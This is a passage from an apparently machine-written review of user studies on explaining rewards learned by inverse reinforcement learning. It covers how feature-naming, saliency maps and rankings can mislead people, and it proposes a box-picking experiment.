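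The explanation changed people's behaviour. Most reported focusing on the named feature, and their movements varied more on the others. But they interpreted the request in two ways. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some stayed as far away as they could, while others moved closer than before to demonstrate a safe working distance. They knew which feature to think about, but not what the robot had got wrong. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

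In this study, the robot always named the right feature. Naming the wrong one could do harm, because the algorithm would discount good demonstrations of that feature while the person kept neglecting the one that mattered. The robot also never asked whether people cared about the feature, which Merker and colleagues propose doing first.

### False confidence

An incomplete explanation can lead people to trust a flawed reward or to correct the wrong part of it. In Mahmud and colleagues' dog task, unsigned explanations misled even a tester who never made a mistake, because the explanations looked the same whether the reward favoured stopping for dogs or driving at them.

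People can also feel helped by an explanation that misleads them. In the study by Merker and colleagues, equal numbers of people preferred watching the robot's planned movement and hearing the feature's name. One participant said that seeing the path made flaws easier to identify and correct. But people who watched the movement often misidentified the neglected feature, and their demonstrations made the reward slightly worse on average. The study had only 12 participants, so the preferences are a rough guide, but they show that asking people which explanation they like cannot replace testing what they learned from it.

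A larger study found that an explanation can improve people's general account of an agent without reliably improving their predictions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, whose experiment first appeared in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), divided 124 non-experts into four groups and had them study an agent that played a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars that broke down the agent's expected future reward by type, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both scored significantly better on understanding the agent than the group that saw neither. But seeing both took far more mental effort, and in some situations this group was worse than all the others at predicting the agent's next action.

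The explanations in that experiment described an agent's decisions, not a reward inferred from demonstrations, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about IRL. These results also don't show how sure people were of their wrong answers. To measure false confidence directly, researchers would need to ask people how certain they are and compare that with their accuracy, for both sound and flawed rewards.

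Collecting people's judgements before they see any explanation is a simple way to prevent the explanation from swaying those judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a reward fits a person's wishes by comparing the person's ranking of behaviour with the ranking that the reward implies. But the comparison covers only the behaviour that the person ranks. A reward that favours driving at dogs without their owners would pass if every dog in the ranked drives was with its owner.

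No published user study appears to have tested whether explanations help people judge or correct a reward that IRL learned from images. The box-picking task of Hwang and colleagues would suit such a study. Researchers could train some reward networks on data in which the larger box is always red, and others on data in which the colours vary. They could then show people saliency maps or contrasting videos and ask which networks reward size and which reward colour. Swapping the colours of the boxes and checking how each network's reward changes would give the correct answers.
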